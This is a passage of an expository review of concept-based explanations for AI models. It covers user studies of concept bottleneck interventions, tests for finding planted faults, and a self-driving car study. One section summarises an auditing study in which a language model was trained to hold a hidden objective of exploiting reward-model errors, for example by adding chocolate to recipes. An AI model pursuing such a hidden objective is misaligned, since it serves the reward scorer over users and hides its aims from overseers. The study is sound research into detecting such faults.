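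Participants found it easier to connect names with parts of the picture in this version than in any other, and they preferred it to the basic display. One person said it contained more information but didn't feel like it did. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model didn't differ significantly between versions. They rated each version across heatmaps, concepts and prototypes together, so the preference isn't specific to concepts. The published comparison relies on ratings and interviews and doesn't report how accurately people read the explanations.

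It is also unclear whether people benefited from getting details on request or just from having them, because the basic concept display had no dots. A fairer comparison would include a version that keeps all the dots and names on the screen. If people did worse with that version, there would be good evidence for showing details one at a time, but if they did equally well, hiding the details would only reduce clutter.

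*ConceptExplainer* (2022) lets users explore the concepts behind many classes. Ten people with no expertise in deep learning used it for tasks such as finding the concepts that seven kinds of vehicle have in common. A study this small can show whether beginners can use an interface, but it can't reliably measure how much exploration adds to their understanding. Exploration also takes effort, and many of the Merlin users weren't willing to make much. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore recommend a first view that works as an explanation on its own, for people who never ask for details.

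## Letting users change the concepts

Hovering over a concept changes only what a user sees. In a CBM, a user who notices that the model has missed a sparrow's striped chest can also switch that concept on, and the model recomputes its answer. Researchers call this an intervention. Koh and colleagues expected experts to use interventions to fix a model's mistakes, and two teams have since tested whether people make better decisions when they can intervene.

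### Correcting and probing

An intervention replaces some of the concept values that a CBM's concept detector g passes to f, which computes the answer. It applies to only one input and leaves the model unchanged. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra instead remove unwanted concepts permanently and retrain the model.

People intervene for two reasons, one of which is to correct a concept. The email model has weights of 2 for time pressure and 0.5 for a request, and it answers "urgent" when the score is above 1. If g fails to detect the deadline in "Please send the signed form by noon", the score is 0.5 and the answer is "not urgent". A user who switches time pressure on raises the score to 2.5, which changes the answer to "urgent".

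The other reason to change a concept is to find out what the answer depends on. Suppose g has detected both concepts correctly. A user switches the request off, and the answer is still "urgent". The user then switches the request back on and time pressure off, and the answer changes. The user now knows that the answer depends on time pressure in this case. This resembles counterfactual simulation, except that the model works out the new answer, so the user doesn't have to predict it.

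*Measuring What Matters* (2026) also counts changes to the input as interventions, such as enhancing the dots in a skin photo until the model detects them. In the experiments below, people changed the concept values directly.

### Tests in which a program makes the changes

Most evidence that interventions work comes from automated tests. A program changes the concepts, usually with the help of the correct labels, and researchers measure

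gain = accuracy after the changes − accuracy before them.

Koh and colleagues found that correcting two concepts reduced the typical error of their x-ray model from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. They also found that the same corrections could help one model more than another with similar accuracy, so accuracy doesn't predict how much corrections will help. They cautioned that only human studies could show whether a doctor and a model do better together.

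Automated tests have remained common. Under the heading of human intervention, *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test in which a program strengthened every concept labelled as present in each photo. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos, rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. The changes fixed 41% of the model's errors and made 2.7% of its correct answers wrong. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a model that describes a photo in words and then classifies the description. A program added the most important concept of the photo's true class to the description, which raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the classes that the model most often got wrong. A user would have to know the true class to follow this procedure, and so wouldn't need the model.

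Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that these automated tests assume users always notice when a concept needs changing and always change it correctly. The results are best read as the gain a perfect user would achieve.

### Emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran the largest test with real users. In Study 1, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. Most people know what a suspicious email looks like, but they may disagree about concepts such as "operational tone". In Study 2, 342 people decided whether a bird was a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Few people know these species, but concepts such as a striped chest are easy to see.

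Each model used six concepts, a number that Bogani and colleagues kept low to avoid overloading people. Three counted towards each answer:

| | Concepts for the first answer | Concepts for the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Emails | Fraudulent: problem alert, time pressure, attachment interaction | Legitimate: update notification, operational tone, reply request |
| Sparrows | Le Conte's: warm-coloured eyebrow, warm-coloured chest, plain sides | Savannah: crested head, white throat, striped chest |

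Participants worked with no support, with the model's label only, with the label and fixed concepts, or with the label and concepts they could edit. The concepts appeared as boxes, blue if the model had detected them and grey if it hadn't. In the editable version, clicking a box switched its concept on or off and updated the label. Everyone classified ten items without learning whether they were right, and the five most accurate people in each condition received a £5 bonus. Bogani and colleagues removed the senders' addresses from the emails so people couldn't rely on a clue that the model didn't use.

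A click did more than swap "absent" for "present". Behind each box was a value between −1 and 1, and a click replaced it with a full +1 or −1. Suppose each Savannah concept has a weight of +1, each Le Conte's concept has a weight of −1, and a positive total means Savannah. (These weights are invented.) The model detects a Savannah sparrow's crested head (0.1) and white throat (0.2), misses its striped chest (−0.6), and wrongly detects a warm-coloured chest (0.3). The eyebrow is at −0.1 and the plain sides are at −0.2. The total is

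0.1 + 0.2 − 0.6 + 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.3,

so the model answers "Le Conte's". Switching the striped chest on changes its value from −0.6 to 1, and the total becomes 1.3. One click is enough to correct the answer, even though the warm-coloured chest is still wrong.

The user can't raise the value for the crested head, which the model detected correctly but weakly. One click would set it to −1, and a second would restore it to 0.1. Two photos with identical boxes can therefore receive different labels, as with the rounded probabilities in the email example. The instructions warned participants about this.

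### Accuracy with and without controls

The model was right on eight of each person's ten items, so anyone who copied every label would have scored 80%.

| | No support | Label only | Fixed concepts | Editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Sparrows, model right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
| Sparrows, model wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |

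The three approximate figures follow from the two rows above them and could be off by up to 5 points because the published percentages are rounded.

With emails, people did significantly better with any of the three kinds of support (the label alone, fixed concepts or editable concepts) than with no support. With sparrows, only the two versions with concepts were significantly better than no support. However, people with concepts did not do significantly better overall than people with the label alone in either study. Letting people edit the concepts added nothing over fixed concepts for emails and one point for sparrows.

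Seeing the concepts didn't reliably prevent over-reliance on the model, and may have done nothing to reduce it. On emails that the model got wrong, people with fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label (p = .047). But people with editable concepts saw the same boxes and had no significant advantage over the label-only group. On sparrow photos that the model got wrong, people with fixed concepts were right only about half the time, compared with about 69% for people without any support, although this difference narrowly missed significance (p = .058).

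Bogani and colleagues excluded 209 of 551 people from the sparrow study, mostly for failing attention checks, compared with 38 of 401 from the email study. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 had no support and only 9 had editable concepts. To keep the groups equal in size, the researchers assigned the last 151 recruits to particular conditions instead of fully at random. The results were the same when they analysed only the first 400 recruits. The uneven exclusions are still a problem, because the group without support was more strictly selected. If attentive people are better at identifying sparrows, this would have made the model's help look less useful than it was.

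### What people changed

People were more likely to change concepts that the model had detected wrongly. For emails, they changed 22% of the wrongly detected concepts and 9% of the correctly detected ones. For sparrows, the figures were 33% and 5%. The gap was probably larger for sparrows because people can check for a white throat more easily than for an operational tone.

Even so, users left about two-thirds of the wrong sparrow concepts uncorrected, although the instructions asked them to correct the concepts even if they agreed with the model's label. An automated test that corrects every wrong concept therefore doesn't measure the effect of the corrections these users actually made.

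About a third of the people who could edit concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). On average, each person made 6.9 edits with emails and 9.6 with sparrows, out of 60 concepts they could have changed.

People's accuracy on emails was almost the same whether or not they had edited a concept (82% with an edit, 83% without). For sparrows, they were right on 88% of the photos where they made an edit and 79% of the others. The difference doesn't show that editing helped, because people who recognised the species might have corrected the boxes afterwards, as instructed, while people who were guessing might have left them alone.

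### Why comparing editors with non-editors misleads

Bogani and colleagues also compared the groups after excluding participants who never edited the concepts. With sparrows, those who did edit were 86% accurate, significantly better than the label-only group at 79% (p = .049). The claim that editable concepts can outperform a label alone depends on this comparison, because the full groups didn't differ significantly.

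Random assignment makes the full groups comparable, but participants chose whether to edit the concepts. Those who did may also have looked more carefully at the bird. The label-only group includes both careful and careless people, and because it had nothing to click, the researchers couldn't remove the careless ones.

The size of the effect fits this explanation. If all 86 people averaged 83% and the 56 editors averaged 86%, the 30 others must have averaged about 77%. Now suppose that editing has no effect at all, and that two-thirds of people score 86% because they are careful while the rest score 77%. The average is

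2/3 × 86% + 1/3 × 77% = 83%,

and leaving out the careless third raises it to 86%, exactly as in the study. The data can't distinguish this story from one in which editing really helped.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge that self-selection may have played a part, but consider it unlikely to be the whole explanation because leaving out non-editors in the email study didn't produce a comparable improvement. But in their regressions, leaving out non-editors raised the odds ratio for a correct answer, relative to people without support, by 24% for emails (from 1.65 to 2.04) and 36% for sparrows (from 1.98 to 2.69). The same kind of selection could therefore have affected both studies.

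The paper also attributes the editors' advantage mainly to greater resistance to the model's errors. Leaving out non-editors raised accuracy from 60% to 65% on sparrows that the model got wrong and from 89% to 91% on those it got right. But there were four times as many of the latter, so they contributed more to the overall gain:

0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points, compared with 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 point.

The editors did significantly better than the label-only group only on photos the model got right. The results therefore don't establish that editing helps people catch wrong answers, which is the main reason for offering it.

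### Confidence, trust and wrong concepts

The kind of support made no significant difference to people's confidence in their email classifications. When classifying sparrows, people with editable concepts were more confident than people without support (median 4 versus 3 on a scale from 0 to 6), but not significantly more confident than those with fixed concepts or the label alone.

A questionnaire with eight statements found no significant differences in trust between the full groups. After leaving out non-editors, the researchers found a difference on one statement, that the system can outperform a novice. Editors agreed with it less than the label-only group, with medians of 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for sparrows. Editing may have shown them how often the model misjudged a concept, or people who already doubted the model may have been more inclined to edit. The same statement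 stood out in both studies, which makes chance a less likely explanation but doesn't show whether the editing or the doubt came first.

Bogani and colleagues also asked whether wrong concepts lead people to reject a right answer. They analysed photos of sparrows that the model had classified correctly, each with zero to two wrong concepts. With fixed concepts, each wrong concept multiplied the odds that a participant classified the bird correctly by 0.72. Starting from 90%, accuracy would fall to 87% with one wrong concept and 82% with two. With editable concepts, each wrong concept raised the odds slightly, by a factor of 1.12 according to the paper's text or 1.21 according to a table.

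The two trends differed significantly (p = .042), and it is plausible that people forgive a mistake they can correct. But the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and the fall when users couldn't change the concepts wasn't significant on its own. Its 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 1.59, so the wrong concepts could have done a lot of harm or no harm at all.

### When editing might help

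Bogani and colleagues conclude that a CBM is most likely to help when people are unsure of the answer, the concepts are easy to identify, and people interact with the model. The two tasks differed in the first two respects, as planned. Participants gave the highest confidence rating to 25% of their email classifications and 12% of their sparrow classifications. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts by hand, they agreed on 90% of the labels for sparrows and 74% for emails.

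The sparrows were both less familiar and easier to describe, so the experiments can't show which property mattered. Testing clear concepts on a familiar task and vague concepts on an unfamiliar one would help separate the two. The evidence for the third condition, interaction, depends on comparing people who chose to edit with people who couldn't.

The studies also differed in whether the concepts were enough to determine the correct answer. This may have mattered, because controls can't repair an answer otherwise. When f received the annotated concepts instead of the detected ones, it classified all 59 test photos of the two sparrows correctly, compared with 93% of 1,000 emails. A perfect score was easier to reach with the birds because the dataset gives every bird of a species the same concepts, but it does mean that a user who set all six boxes to the typical features of a Savannah sparrow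 would get the answer "Savannah". With emails, a user could correct every concept and still get the wrong answer, because some legitimate emails have deadlines and some fraudulent ones ask for a reply.

### Clinicians and Blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two smaller experiments. In the first, 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology each classified ten skin images as showing either a melanoma or a harmless growth called a seborrhoeic keratosis. The model used 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was right on 70% of the images. All the clinicians could edit the concepts, and half also saw heatmaps.

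In the second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 15 games of Blackjack. A model suggested moves in all but the first game. Its concepts were properties of the cards, such as the total of the player's hand. Each of eight groups of 13 people used either an accurate or a less accurate model, and saw either the suggested move alone or the move with fixed concepts, editable concepts, or editable concepts and heatmaps. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched a standard strategy guide, so luck with the cards didn't affect the score.

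The interface put the concepts in a scrollable list to avoid showing too many at once. Each concept had a slider from 0 to 1, and moving it updated the model's answer. Bogani and colleagues criticise the sliders because some concepts are either true or false, such as whether the dealer's card is a ten, and it is unclear what a value of 0.6 would mean for them. They therefore limited their own interface to clicks.

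Furby and colleagues used records of slider edits to distinguish correcting from probing. They counted an edit as a correction if the person changed the concept only once for that case and moved it to within 0.1 of either end of the slider. They counted all other edits as probes. Clinicians made 48 corrections and 45 probes, and Blackjack players made 83 corrections and 160 probes. With the accurate model, only 11 of the players' 84 edits were corrections, compared with 72 of 159 with the less accurate one. People apparently probe a model even when there is little to correct. The rule can misclassify individual edits, since someone who moves a slider to the end out of curiosity and leaves it there counts as correcting.

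Participants made fewer edits over time, except that Blackjack players kept editing wrongly detected concepts at a steady rate. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that people learned how the model worked and then intervened only where necessary. They acknowledge that the novelty may also have worn off.

Blackjack players who saw fixed concepts chose the correct move more often than those who saw only the suggestion. The rates were 91.0% and 84.6% with the accurate model, and 81.4% and 78.1% with the other model. The published p-value for this comparison, .042, comes from a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction. An ordinary two-tailed test would give about .084, which isn't significant.

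Intervening brought no significant gain. Clinicians who intervened were 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't. Among Blackjack players, the p-values were .27 and .195. Participants decided for themselves whether to intervene, so these comparisons have the same weakness as those between editors and non-editors in the sparrow study. The groups are also tiny. Only 7 clinicians intervened and 5 didn't, and two people made almost 60 of the 93 edits.

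Blackjack allows a fairer comparison because the researchers decided which players got fixed concepts and which could edit them with sliders, although the paper doesn't say the assignment was random. With the accurate model and no heatmaps, players with sliders averaged 83.8% if they used them and 86.6% if they didn't. The whole group therefore averaged at most 86.6%, below the 91.0% of players with fixed concepts. With the less accurate model, the sliders group averaged between 75.7% and 84.3%, so it may have done better or worse than the 81.4% of players with fixed concepts. Thirteen people per group is too few to conclude that sliders do harm, but these results show no sign that they help.

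People's edits usually made the concepts more accurate, but didn't improve the model's answers, except with the less accurate Blackjack model. Furby and colleagues suspect that the models weigh concepts differently from people. Only 14 of the clinicians' 93 edits and 29 of the players' 243 changed the model's answer.

Furby and colleagues treat agreement with the model as a sign of trust. They report that clinicians who never intervened agreed with it 81.8% of the time, although it was right only 70% of the time, and conclude that these clinicians trusted it too much. But the figure doesn't fit this group. The five clinicians in it judged 50 images in total, and no whole number out of 50 gives 81.8%. The figure does match 72 out of 88, where 88 is the number of images judged without an edit, including many judged by clinicians who intervened on other images.

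On the 32 images where clinicians made an edit, they agreed with the model's first answer 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues conclude that intervening brought trust closer to the model's true accuracy. But clinicians had most reason to edit when they disagreed with the answer, so the disagreement may have caused the edits. The model may also have been right more often on the images where clinicians made no edits. If it was right on half of the 32 edited images, it must have been right on 77% of the other 88, and an agreement rate of 82% would no longer look excessive.

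People can agree with a model as often as it is right and still trust it at the wrong times. Suppose a model is right on seven images out of ten. A clinician who accepts its three wrong answers and only four of its right ones agrees with it 70% of the time, which matches its accuracy, but diagnoses only four images correctly.

In Blackjack, the trend went the other way. On the 60 moves where players made an edit, they agreed with the model's first suggestion 46 times and with its last one 50 times. Furby and colleagues see a risk of over-trust here, because higher agreement didn't bring a significant gain in accuracy. But players could also increase agreement by moving the sliders until the model suggested the move they already wanted, which wouldn't be a sign of over-trust. The paper's headline figure of 86.7% agreement is even harder to interpret, because it counts a match with any suggestion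 the model made, before or after the edits.

Furby and colleagues report ten p-values without correcting for multiple tests. The smallest is .03, but the correction that Bogani and colleagues used would require each to be below .005. Furby and colleagues also used one-tailed tests in opposite directions, looking for lower agreement with interventions among clinicians and higher agreement among players. A one-tailed test is valid only if researchers choose the direction before they see the data, and Furby and colleagues give no reason to expect opposite effects.

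Several published figures can't be right. The Blackjack table gives an average accuracy of 83.3% for everyone who intervened, but each of the four groups it combines scored at least 83.4%. The labels for people who did and didn't intervene seem to have been swapped. The rows for all users of each model repeat the figures for people who saw only the suggestion. In the table of questionnaire ratings, the column for people who didn't intervene is identical to another group's. The text also compares agreement with model accuracies of 99.8% and 96.4%, but those are the accuracies of the concepts, and the models suggested the correct move 98.9% and 81.3% of the time. These errors don't change the overall findings, but they are a good reason not to rely on small differences between the groups.

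### Comparing the two papers

| Task | People who could edit | Never edited | Accuracy, fixed concepts | Accuracy, editable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 87 | 36% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 86 | 35% | 82% | 83% |
| Skin images | 12 | 42% | no such group | 78% |
| Blackjack, accurate model | 52 with both models | 56% with both models | 91% | 84–87% |
| Blackjack, less accurate model | – | – | 81% | 76–84% |

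The Blackjack accuracies leave out the groups with heatmaps, whose members are included in the other two columns.

Across the papers, many people ignored the controls, and those who used them edited wrong concepts more readily than right ones. Letting people edit the concepts was not significantly better than only showing them in any of the papers.

Compared with a label alone, concepts raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points in Blackjack, 2 points for emails and 3 points for sparrows. Only Furby and colleagues report a significant gain, but the difference between the studies is mostly statistical. Although Bogani and colleagues had far larger groups, they applied a stricter test.

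Averaged across their two studies, with more weight for the more precise one, showing fixed concepts multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.25 compared with a label alone (95% interval 0.99 to 1.57). For someone who is right 80% of the time with a label alone, accuracy would rise to about 83%. In the same average, making the concepts editable multiplies the odds by a further 0.98 (95% interval about 0.77 to 1.25). Starting from 83%, this could mean anything from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 3. Seeing the concepts therefore probably helps a little, and any average benefit from being able to change them is probably small on tasks like these.

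## Anticipating and finding a model's faults

Correcting a concept in a concept bottleneck model (CBM) fixes one answer, but a model's mistakes often share a cause. If a classifier has learned to recognise bedrooms by an estate agent's watermark, someone who discovers this can anticipate its mistakes on new photos, such as labelling a kitchen with the same watermark as a bedroom. Several teams have tested whether explanations help people discover such faults, usually by deliberately building the fault into the model.

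### Planting a fault

Researchers would plant this fault by putting the watermark on most of the bedroom photos in the training data and on few of the others. After training, they would remove it from some test photos. A sharp fall in accuracy on bedrooms would confirm that the model relied on the watermark. Participants would then see explanations of the model's decisions and say what they thought it relied on, and the researchers could mark each answer right or wrong. With an ordinary model, nobody knows the right answer, so a participant's convincing answer about a watermark might be false.

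The experiment also needs a model without the fault. Suppose 90% of participants say the faulty model relies on the watermark. If 85% say the same about a model that ignores it, the explanations have barely helped them tell the two apart.

### Captions in the photo

In the paper that introduced TCAV, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues wrote captions into photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained several networks on versions of the data with different shares of wrong captions. If every photo of a cab has the word "cab" at the bottom, a network can learn to recognise the caption instead of the cab. If the captions are random, only the rest of the picture is useful. To find out what each network had learned, the researchers tested it on photos without captions. Its accuracy would drop only if it had relied on the captions.

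The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched the results of this test, but the human part of the experiment tested saliency maps. Fifty Mechanical Turk workers each completed six tasks, covering the three classes and two kinds of saliency map for a single network. In each task, they saw four photos with their maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model.

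The workers identified the more important of the two only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With 300 judgements, the margin of error is about 6 points either way, or somewhat more because each worker made six judgements. The workers were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

None of the participants saw a TCAV score. The experiment is good evidence that people misread saliency maps, but it compares people's reading of those maps with scores computed by TCAV. A group that saw the scores would probably have done well, since a high score for "caption" beside a low score for "picture" makes the answer almost obvious. The researchers had also chosen the two concepts, so nobody had to guess that a network might be relying on captions.

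The same paper describes a doctor who used TCAV on a model with a real fault. The model grades diabetic eye disease and often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that a type of lesion typical of moderate disease also counted towards the mild grade, and the doctor said she would like to tell the model to give that lesion less weight for mild cases. This is an example of how an expert might use concept scores, but a single case without a comparison can't show how often the scores would help experts correctly identify a model's fault.

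### Synthetic animals and a simple baseline

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) did show concepts to people. They generated pictures of two kinds of imaginary animal, Peekies and Stretchies, which differ in the position of their legs. Because a program drew every picture, they could also link other attributes, such as the animal's colour, to one kind and measure how much each attribute affected a classifier's output. Participants had to work out which attributes affected the classifier's output.

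The 240 participants saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- The baseline was a set of example pictures grouped by the classifier's output, from confident Peekies to confident Stretchies.
- The counterfactual explanations showed how an animal would have to change for the classifier's answer to change.
- The concept-based explanations showed concepts that an algorithm had discovered in the network, illustrated by pictures instead of names.

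People given the baseline identified the relevant attributes better than people given concept-based explanations. People given counterfactual explanations did about as well overall as those given the baseline, and identified some attributes more accurately.

This result is stronger evidence against concept-based explanations than Ramaswamy and colleagues' inconclusive comparison with example photos. Sixt and colleagues also asked what the classifier responded to, rather than which class it would predict, and people need to know what it responds to in order to foresee its mistakes.

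The baseline may have done well because it made comparison easy. If the pictures at one end are mostly blue and those at the other end mostly red, people can quickly see that colour may matter. With discovered concepts, they first have to decide what each group of pictures has in common, and colour, shape and leg position all appear in the same part of the picture. The result applies most directly to unnamed concepts. A list with labels such as "blue body" and "legs far apart" would remove that step, although someone would have to choose the right names first.

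Another advantage of synthetic animals is that participants have no expectations about them. Someone shown a classifier of huskies and wolves may guess that snow matters because they have heard of such faults, but they wouldn't already know that Stretchies tend to be blue.

### Faults that nobody has named

In many tests of explanations, the evaluator already knows the planted fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) questioned this practice in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in general, like the link between the watermark and bedrooms. The researchers trained models to rely on such cues, including a visible tag in the image and a blurred background, and checked that the models did so.

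They then examined three kinds of explanation: methods that highlight pixels, TCAV-style concept scores, and methods that rank training examples by their influence on a prediction. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know which cue to look for, especially when the cue was the blurred background. Pixel highlighting also sometimes indicated that a model relied on the planted cue when it didn't.

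Concept scores can miss a model's faults partly because TCAV tests only the concepts that someone has thought of. If nobody collects examples of blurred pictures, TCAV will not produce a score for blur.

A longer list of concepts makes it more likely that the right one is included, but it also produces more false alarms. Suppose a test detects a real dependence 80% of the time and raises a false alarm for 5% of the concepts that a model ignores. (These figures are invented.) An analyst who tests 100 concepts, of which the model wrongly relies on one, can expect

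0.8 true alarms and 99 × 0.05 = 4.95 false ones,

so only about one alarm in seven is real. An analyst who has good reason to suspect one particular concept, and gives it an even chance of being the fault, can trust an alarm far more:

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 94%.

The test is equally good in both cases. A study that tells participants to check for a watermark therefore measures how well they can confirm a suspicion, so its detection rate will be too high for users who start without that suspicion.

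A model's reliance on a blurred background is also hard to find because a heatmap that highlights the background doesn't show whether the model responds to the furniture, the colour of the wall or the blur. A highlighted tag is easier to interpret, since the user can see what is wrong. Colin and colleagues raised the same problem for images of foxes.

### Teams searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave a language model a fault and kept it secret from the people looking for it. They trained the model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. The model learned to do whatever its training suggested reward models would score highly, even when this didn't help the user. For example, it added chocolate to recipes that didn't need it.

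Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. They had to find worrying behaviour and explain its cause. Three teams succeeded. Their techniques included studying features from sparse autoencoders, provoking the model into revealing behaviour, and searching its training data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and had no access to its internals or training data.

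Like a user given unnamed concepts, an auditor who uses a sparse autoencoder has to work out what each feature means from the texts in which it is active. A feature that responds to passages about reward models' errors is valuable because it suggests a hypothesis nobody had before, which TCAV can't do.

The exercise shows that skilled people can find a fault without being told what it is, but not how much the features helped, because the teams that had them also had the training data. With only four teams, even the link between access and success is uncertain. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a 25% chance that it was the team with the least access.

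The planted objective may also have been easier to find than one picked up by accident. The researchers created it partly by training the model on documents that describe the errors of reward models, so a team that found those documents had most of the answer. A model with an accidental objective might have no such documents in its training data.

In a follow-up, Marks and colleagues examined eight auditing techniques with investigators who knew the objective. This helps show what each technique can reveal, but someone who knows the objective also knows which features to look at. To measure how much the features themselves help, researchers could give many teams the same data and tools, but give only half of them the autoencoder.

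### Removing a concept to repair the model

In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) tested whether people could fix a model's faults by removing concepts from a post-hoc CBM. Because the model's last step is a weighted sum, setting a concept's weight for a class to zero removes its direct effect on that class in every photo, whereas an intervention affects only one photo.

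Suppose most of the beds in the training photos have a dog on them, and the model has learned these weights:

| Class | Pillow | Dog | Armrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Sofa | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

A photo of a dog on a sofa, with an armrest and no pillow, scores 2.0 for "bed" and 1.5 for "sofa", so the model wrongly predicts "bed". If a user removes "dog" from the bed class, the score for "bed" falls to 0 and the model predicts "sofa". The user needs no data to make this change, only the knowledge that a dog isn't part of a bed.

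In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' user study, such edits significantly improved models used in a new setting, without any retraining or data from that setting. By contrast, in the experiments on sparrows and emails, letting people edit concepts had almost no benefit beyond that of showing them. Pruning probably helped more because people only have to notice that a concept doesn't belong in a class's list, and one good decision improves many answers. To correct a CBM's concepts, they must inspect each photo and notice what the model missed.

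The list also makes faults much easier to find, because a user can see "dog" named among the main concepts for "bed". If the concept bank had no entry for dogs, the same fault might appear as higher weights on "fur" and "collar", or not appear at all. The study is therefore evidence that people can repair faults the concept bank has words for, but it doesn't show how they would deal with something like a blurred background.

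Removing a concept can also do harm. With the weights above, a photo of a dog on a bed without a visible pillow scores 2.0 for "bed" before the edit and 0 after it, because "dog" was the only concept supporting the correct answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also describe a version of their model that adds a second route from the network's activations to the answer, to recover accuracy lost in the bottleneck. Information about dogs can still affect the answer through that route after "dog" is deleted from the list.

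### Concepts inside a self-driving car

The most realistic test so far took place in a moving car. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues at MIT and Motional, an autonomous vehicle company, reported it in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (*Nature*, September 2026). Their method, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), adds a concept bottleneck to a planner, the part of the system that decides where the car should go next.

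The planner works in four steps:

1. It generates 146 possible trajectories for the next few seconds.
2. It combines each trajectory with a summary of the scene to produce a set of numbers, zᵢ.
3. A network called the reward model turns each zᵢ into a score.
4. The planner chooses the trajectory with the best score.

CW-Net replaces the third step. A concept classifier C first estimates which concepts apply to the scene and trajectory, and a new reward model R′ computes the score from those estimates:

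scoreᵢ = R′(C(zᵢ)).

This is the same structure as f(g(x)) in a CBM. Kenny and colleagues left the earlier parts of the planner unchanged. They trained C to predict concept labels and R′ to choose the same trajectory as the original planner, and gave the two goals equal weight.

They trained two versions before the paper appeared in *Nature*, with different concepts:

| Version | The car's own movement | The car's surroundings |
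|---|---|---|
| 500,000 scenes, 8 concepts | left, right, straight, slow, stopped | approaching a stopped vehicle, intersection, within 3 metres of another vehicle |
| 3 million scenes, 10 concepts | slow, stopped, fast | stop sign, traffic light, intersection, pedestrian, cyclist, following a vehicle, pick-up and drop-off zone |

Each scene came with 141 additional trajectories, so these datasets amount to 70.5 million and 423 million examples. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* gives the number as 130 million.

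The person in the driver's seat sees a dashboard that shows how active each concept is while the car drives. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, gives "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" and "Close to Cyclist" as examples. Tomov, who works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors, reports that adding the concepts changed driving performance by less than 1%.

The concepts on the dashboard differ in how much they explain. "Stopped" doesn't explain why a car has stopped, and the driver can feel a left turn without reading about it. The concepts for the surroundings are more informative because they suggest a reason. However, the dashboard doesn't show how R′ combines them, so a driver who sees two active concepts has to guess which one explains the car's behaviour.

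### The cone and the cyclist

Kenny and colleagues chose an experimental planner with known weaknesses, so they didn't need to plant a fault. They chose it partly so that the car would do surprising things that needed explaining. In simulation, the original planner avoided collisions in more than 90% of cases when it followed a lane or slowed down from high speed, but in only 81% when it started from a stop.

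On the road, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the safety driver assumed the cone was the reason. The dashboard suggested a different reason, as it showed "approaching stopped vehicle" as active although there was no such vehicle. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone.

Removing the cone disproved the driver's theory, but it is weaker evidence that the stopped-vehicle concept caused the stop, since something else in the scene could have. A direct test would switch off that concept, as users do when they probe a CBM, and check whether the planner chose a different trajectory. The explanation can show that the planner treats the scene as having a stopped vehicle ahead, but not what in the scene is responsible.

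In the second case, the car kept stopping for a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the cyclist concept was barely active, and the driver became more careful around cyclists. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that later analysis found the car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner wasn't set up to use that information. The planner chose unsafe trajectories, and a backup braking system stopped the car.

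This case shows that good behaviour can be weak evidence that a model is sound. Each successful stop gave the driver more reason to trust a planner that would have hit the cyclist. A driver who knows about the fault can slow down earlier or take over instead of depending on the backup.

It also shows that explaining the planner doesn't always explain what the car does. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but that can't be true of the cyclist case, in which the backup system braked and the planner's concepts played no part. The driver could learn something only because the expected concept was missing. It might have been missing because the planner lacked the information, or because the concept classifier failed to find information the planner had. It took further analysis to establish which was true.

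### Predicting the car's behaviour

Both road cases are anecdotes about what a driver believed before and after seeing the concepts. They can't show how often the dashboard would help, so Kenny and colleagues also ran online studies. According to The Rundown, one had 39 participants: nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another compared concept explanations with information about the car's speed and steering, and analysed the answers of 99 people who passed attention checks.

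MIT News reports that the explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict what the car would do. In the study with 99 people, they also improved predictions of surprising events. Nine experts are too few to show whether experts benefit more or less than other people, and as Motional employees they may already have known how the planner behaved.

Speed and steering make a good comparison because several of CW-Net's concepts only describe the car's movement. A group without any information would have been at a disadvantage even if the other concepts were useless. When people who are shown the concepts do better than people who know the speed and steering, the gain is more likely to come from concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle".

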